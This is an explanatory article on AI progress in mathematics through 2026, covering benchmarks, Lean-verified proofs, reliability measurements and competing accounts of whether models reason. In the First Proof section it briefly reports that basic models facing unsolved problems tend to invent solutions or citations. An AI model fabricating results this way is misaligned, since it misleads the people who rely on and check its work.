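In 2021 the best GSM8K score was 55%. By mid-2024, GPT-4o solved 92.9% of GSM1k, whose problems Scale AI had written after GSM8K and kept private, so memorised GSM8K questions cannot explain that score. On MATH, the best model of 2021 solved about 4% of the hardest problems. Later, o1-mini solved 78.5% of a set of edited MATH problems that are harder than the originals and need a different method. Scores have risen similarly on the AIME, which has new questions every year.

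The gains are therefore not mostly memory, if memory means recalling test questions. Some researchers still make a broader version of the memory claim. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) cites many studies as showing that models have no true mathematical understanding and solve problems only by complex pattern matching. Mirzadeh and colleagues take a similar view, but they define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal. Models that solve thousands of unseen word problems by writing out valid steps seem to meet that definition, at least for familiar types of problems.

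The hard edits test a less familiar type of problem, and the evidence from them is mixed. On some problems, the best models of early 2025 applied an old method without checking whether it still fit, which is what critics mean by pattern matching. Yet they still solved more than three-quarters of the set.

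## How the gains in mathematics since 2024 have been interpreted

A model that solves newly written word problems can't be repeating answers it has seen. Open problems are a stricter test, because nobody has written down the answers. Since 2025, language models have solved many open problems, yet models of the same generation still miss some questions that most people answer in a minute.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

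In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. djbinder (2026) points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that this put them level with the best high school students in the world.

First Proof, a project run by a team of mathematicians, tested models on research mathematics instead of school competition problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that a pilot round in February 2026 had mixed results, with AI companies' internal systems far ahead of their public ones. For the second round, in June, the organisers collected ten unpublished problems from many areas of mathematics and admitted only publicly available models. They paid experts to spend two days grading the answers. A proof counted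 as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, roughly the standard for a journal's "accept with minor revisions".

OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. The best system, IMProofBench, solved six or seven using the same ChatGPT model, but it could also consult other companies' models when it got stuck. The scores are ranges because a few answers were borderline. With so few problems, a lead of two could be chance. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gives the top score as six and judges that the models fell short of leading mathematicians.

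That judgement soon looked outdated. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen without any outside force. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge posted a four-page note on 20 November announcing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, along with 17 million lines of Lean code.

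The largest single release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on roughly 9% of them. Of the 372 papers, 63% solve their problem completely and another 27% solve special cases. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

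### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a mathematical statement together with its proof. A very short example says that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum:

`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` is the statement, which covers any two natural numbers *a* and *b*. The part after it is the proof, which here only cites a theorem already in Lean's library. If the proof cited `Nat.mul_comm` instead, the corresponding fact about multiplication, Lean would reject it with an error.

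Lean checks long proofs the same way. Tactics, the procedures that fill in small steps, can search for a proof by any method, because a small program called the kernel checks everything they produce against a fixed set of logical rules. A writer can leave a gap by typing `sorry`, but Lean flags it. The result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed.

Lean matters so much for language models because it checks every step of a proof. A model that makes a mistake every few hundred steps can't write a reliable million-step proof in ordinary language, and no person has time to check one. In Lean, a mistake produces an error message and the model tries that step again. This can take time, but the finished proof contains no wrong steps.

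Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Earlier work on the miniF2F benchmark found that the formal and ordinary-language versions differed for more than half of its problems. This check is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians need to read only the few lines of the statement and the definitions they rely on, not the other 17 million lines. Checking hundreds of results at once is a bigger job. About 42% of OpenAI's October papers came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet compared the formal statements with the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others, which they call normal for research at this level.

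### Sixteen right answers

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tests models from the same period on easy questions. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but need the same reasoning. In one prompt, the model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

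Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times on 18 models, without search or code. They estimated the chance that a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The estimate for one prompt is the share of all possible sets of four from the six runs that contain no mistake.

| Correct runs out of 6 | Sets of four with no mistake | Score for the prompt |
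|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| 5 | 5 of 15 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 1 of 15 | 6.7% |
| 3 or fewer | 0 of 15 | 0% |

A family's score is the product of its four prompt scores, so one wrong run in 24 cuts it from 100% to 33.3%. This is much harsher than ordinary accuracy. A model that gets each attempt right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 16 right only 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶).

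The table compares that kind of calculation with the models' actual results. The third column shows each model's single-attempt accuracy raised to the 16th power. The last two columns give the measured scores for all 16 attempts on two of the exam's four categories.

| Model | One attempt (%) | 16 attempts, if errors were independent (%) | 16 attempts, measured (%) | Mathematical and algorithmic (%) | Vision (%) |
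|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 70 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 59 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 49 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 34 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 23 | 63.0 | 75.2 | 51.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 1 | 25.6 | 30.0 | 21.3 |

Every model did far better than it would have if its errors had been independent, because its mistakes were concentrated on certain prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra failed about 2% of the prompts almost every time and got nearly all the others right every time. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model never got right and half from prompts it got right only sometimes.

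Vision was the weakest category for 16 of the 18 models. GPT-6.2 Astra was an exception, with its lowest score, 88.9%, on reasoning and language. Scores on the mathematical and algorithmic items were among the highest. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on them, which is the score that a single wrong answer in 960 runs produces.

That strength depends on written steps. Kelly and colleagues also ran the models with their reasoning effort turned down. The token counts below are averages over the whole exam and aren't comparable between companies.

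| Model | Reasoning tokens, high → low effort | Mathematical and algorithmic (%) | Vision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6,616 → 29 | 97.5 → 55.1 | 69.9 → 66.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 204 → 14 | 98.3 → 57.2 | 90.2 → 83.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 9,852 → 787 | 97.5 → 95.8 | 77.3 → 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5,162 → 252 | 75.2 → 72.8 | 51.5 → 51.9 |

Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra, which wrote almost nothing at low effort, lost more than 40 points on the mathematical items. The two models that still wrote a few hundred tokens lost two or three points. When Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote no reasoning, its score fell from 69.6% to 2.2%. Vision scores mostly changed much less, probably because a model that has misread a picture, for example by miscounting the objects in it, gains little from reasoning longer.

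The exam tests arithmetic less than the category's name suggests. Only three of its 40 mathematical and algorithmic families involve plain calculation. Thirteen test whether a model follows strict instructions, and most of the others involve sorting lists, editing strings or applying made-up rules to symbols.

Models also fail more often on these questions than in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model from a panel of mid-2026 systems had got it wrong. Most of the models they tested came out after that panel, so the prompts weren't chosen against those particular models, but they are still the kind of question on which models are known to be weak.

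The exam shows that models are less reliable than one would expect from their best results, but not that they are less reliable than people. Four people tried each original prompt with pen and paper, and the exam includes only prompts that at least three of them solved. On those prompts, people were right 90.8% of the time. A person who erred independently at that rate would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time, well below the rate for most models in the table. But nobody asked people to do all 16, and someone who has worked out a puzzle once would probably get it right again.

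### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that language models have a flaw that training can't remove. They write one token at a time and never take one back. If each token has a probability *e* of ruining the answer, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

At an error rate of *e* = 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 tries. LeCun concluded that long answers are bound to go wrong and that reliable reasoning needs a different kind of system.

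Long addition is the best evidence for this. *AI-rithmetic* credits LeCun with the formula it uses for errors at close carries, and the formula fits them quite well. A sum written out directly also meets LeCun's conditions unusually closely, since the model can't revise a digit it has written and one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

Even here the formula needs adjusting, because the risk of error is concentrated in the close carries instead of being spread over every token, and GPT-5 sometimes added longer numbers more accurately than shorter ones.

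The formula does worse on other tasks. The results of Humanity's First Exam rule out independent errors, at least on short questions. The research proofs are a bigger problem for the formula. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results took 1 million to 20 million tokens. If any wrong token ruined the solution, a model would need a per-token error rate below about one in 1.4 million to finish a million-token solution half the time. A model that slips on thousand-digit sums is unlikely to be that accurate. It much more likely makes many mistakes and recovers from them.

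The formula wrongly assumes that no error can be undone. Suppose a Lean proof has 10,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time. Without checking, the model writes a correct proof about once in 22,000 attempts. If Lean rejects each bad step and the model tries again, the same error rate lets it finish the proof in about 10,010 attempts at individual steps, because only about ten of them fail.

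Someone who accepts LeCun's argument can reply that the correction comes from outside the language model. The First Proof results give this some support. According to Howlett, a basic model given an unsolved problem tends to respond that the problem is too hard, or to make up a solution or a citation. Developers address this by using other models to check its work and push it to continue. On this view, the software around the model does the reasoning, using guesses that the model supplies.

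The reply is weaker than it seems, because reasoning models also correct themselves without outside help, as GPT-6.1 Sol's results on thousand-digit sums suggest. LeCun's argument still applies, but only to answers that a model writes without a chance to go back and correct them.

A related view is that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued this based on tests with altered word problems. Humanity's First Exam adds some evidence, since in 8% of wrong answers the model solved a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. The First Proof organisers also saw models do well by finding obscure references and trying familiar techniques on new problems. One model carried out a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had considered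 but found too tedious.

The mathematician Roman Sauer gives an example that makes it harder to say whether applying an old technique in a new place is pattern matching. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to the October release, Sauer describes a favourite trick: replacing a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, another branch of mathematics. The trick and two papers that use it turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as problems can be. The ingredients came from the literature, as one would expect if the model were pattern matching, but Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative". He also remarks that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If reusing a trick in unexpected places counts as reasoning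 when Sauer does it, it is hard to say why it shouldn't count when a model does it.

### A jagged frontier

Many researchers accept that the models reason and focus on explaining why their performance is uneven. The usual name for this unevenness is the "jagged frontier", a phrase from a 2023 Harvard Business School working paper. The boundary between what AI can and can't do doesn't follow human ideas of difficulty, so a model may manage a very hard task and fail a related easy one.

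The main argument that language models really reason is that they have produced results found in no training text. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. djbinder also recalls that people were mocking the same kind of model for its multiplication a few years ago, and links to *Faith and Fate*, the paper on three-digit products.

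djbinder found no support for the objection that AI may be good mainly at finding counterexamples, where a long search can settle a question without much insight. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results that people had found over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share among OpenAI's results, 78 of 372, or 21%.

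Another objection was that the successes came from one area of mathematics. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes were among the problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that mathematicians were studying what makes those problems unusual. Two months later, OpenAI's papers covered most broad areas of mathematics. Tim Santens, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, had thought of one of the results as "complete science fiction". In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that mathematicians who come to understand the "clever new ideas" in the papers could do many new things with them.

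djbinder's count does have a weakness as evidence about models. It includes problems that people solved with heavy AI help, so it can't show how much of the thinking the models did. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and the credit for the Navier–Stokes result is in dispute. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, treats the episode as a question about what counts as an AI discovery at all. The October release is cleaner evidence on this point, since OpenAI's model worked through thousands of problems at an average cost of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which leaves little room for expert guidance on any one of them.

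Kelly and colleagues interpret the top models' failures on easy problems as inconsistent use of an ability they had, since these models solved nearly every family of problems at least once. When a strong model failed a family, it usually failed only one of its four prompts, and models from different companies often failed the same one. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version accounted for 78 failures in 108 runs, and the other three accounted for 11 in total. Small changes in wording or layout can evidently have a large effect, and a similar one on models trained separately.

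People are uneven too, but in a different way. On the 315 candidate questions that Kelly and colleagues gave them, people scored lowest on mathematics (76%) and highest on vision (84%). On the final exam, the models scored highest on mathematics (98%) and lowest on vision (83%). People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. A frontier that looks jagged to a person might look fairly smooth if measured against the models' own strengths.

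For people, arithmetic is the foundation of advanced mathematics, and someone who can prove theorems can nearly always add. *AI-rithmetic*, a paper by Google researchers, finds that language models do not follow this order and do not behave like machines that build complex skills from simple ones. Their behaviour depends on design choices such as how the tokenizer splits numbers. The paper accepts that tools or extra training could probably fix long addition, but it doubts that developers can make a generally reliable system by repairing such weaknesses one at a time, because nobody can fully predict where the next one will be.

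The jagged frontier describes the uneven pattern of models' abilities but doesn't predict which tasks they will be able to do, which is its main weakness as an explanation.

### Progress where a computer can check the answer

A third interpretation does make predictions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that AI has improved quickly on tasks where success is easy to verify, and that a "growing chasm" separates these from open-ended tasks. They are writing about AI research, not mathematics. In their first test, AI agents had to do open-ended research and write it up, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

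Mathematics fits the argument well because few other subjects allow so much automatic checking. Training reasoning models depends on problems whose answers a program can check, and Lean extends this checking from final answers to whole proofs. A model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes, without a person reviewing them.

The search for elliptic curves of high rank is a small example. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Mathematicians look for solutions in which *x* and *y* are fractions, and a geometric rule combines known solutions into new ones. The rank is, roughly, how many independent solutions are needed to generate all the rest when there are infinitely many. Finding a curve of high rank takes an enormous search, but checking one is easy because a computer only has to confirm that the listed solutions satisfy the equation and are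 independent.

In the late summer of 2026, Claude beat the record for the highest known rank of an elliptic curve within days, finding curves of rank 30 and 31, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. People had needed 18 years for their previous improvement, according to Spektrum's German report *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. By 17 October, the mathematicians Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li held the record again with a curve of rank at least 32 (theHigherGeometer, 2026).

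Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, treated the race in November as a sign of AI's current limits. The AI-assisted searches that raised the record from 29 to 32 used a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006, and they made no progress on the deeper question of whether ranks can grow without limit. Kapoor and colleagues' account would lead one to expect this pattern of fast progress on the part that a computer can score and little on the part that needs a new idea. This is only one problem, though, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that models can also help with deep questions.

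Some evidence doesn't fit the view that models improve most where answers are easy to check automatically. More than half of OpenAI's October papers came without a complete Lean proof, so a good deal of the progress is in mathematics written for human readers, which is much harder to check automatically. Addition is the easiest thing to check, since a program can produce unlimited sums with known answers, yet models that answer directly still get long ones wrong. Counting mugs in a picture also has a definite answer, and it remains one of the things models do worst.

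The account could still hold if checkable answers are necessary but not sufficient for fast progress. Developers also have to train on the task, and a company has little reason to spend computing time on long addition when a Python interpreter does it perfectly. This explanation is plausible for addition but less convincing for vision, where reliable counting would be valuable and no simple tool provides it. Models seem to have trouble perceiving the image, and training against correct answers may not help much if a model can't see what it got wrong.

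Mathematics also has parts that no program can score. Mathematicians mostly want to understand why a theorem is true, and Lean can certify 17 million lines without making the argument any easier to understand. In 2026, the organisers of the Mathathon, a planned student event at Caltech, first meant to have 100 teams use AI to attack open problems. Several thousand people signed a letter against the idea, partly because they feared a flood of poor papers. After talks with the opponents, the organisers changed the task to finding new proofs of old results, where human readers still have to decide whether a new version is clearer. One organiser began collecting proofs that are long and hard to follow, including one of more than 250 pages that fills an entire 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*.
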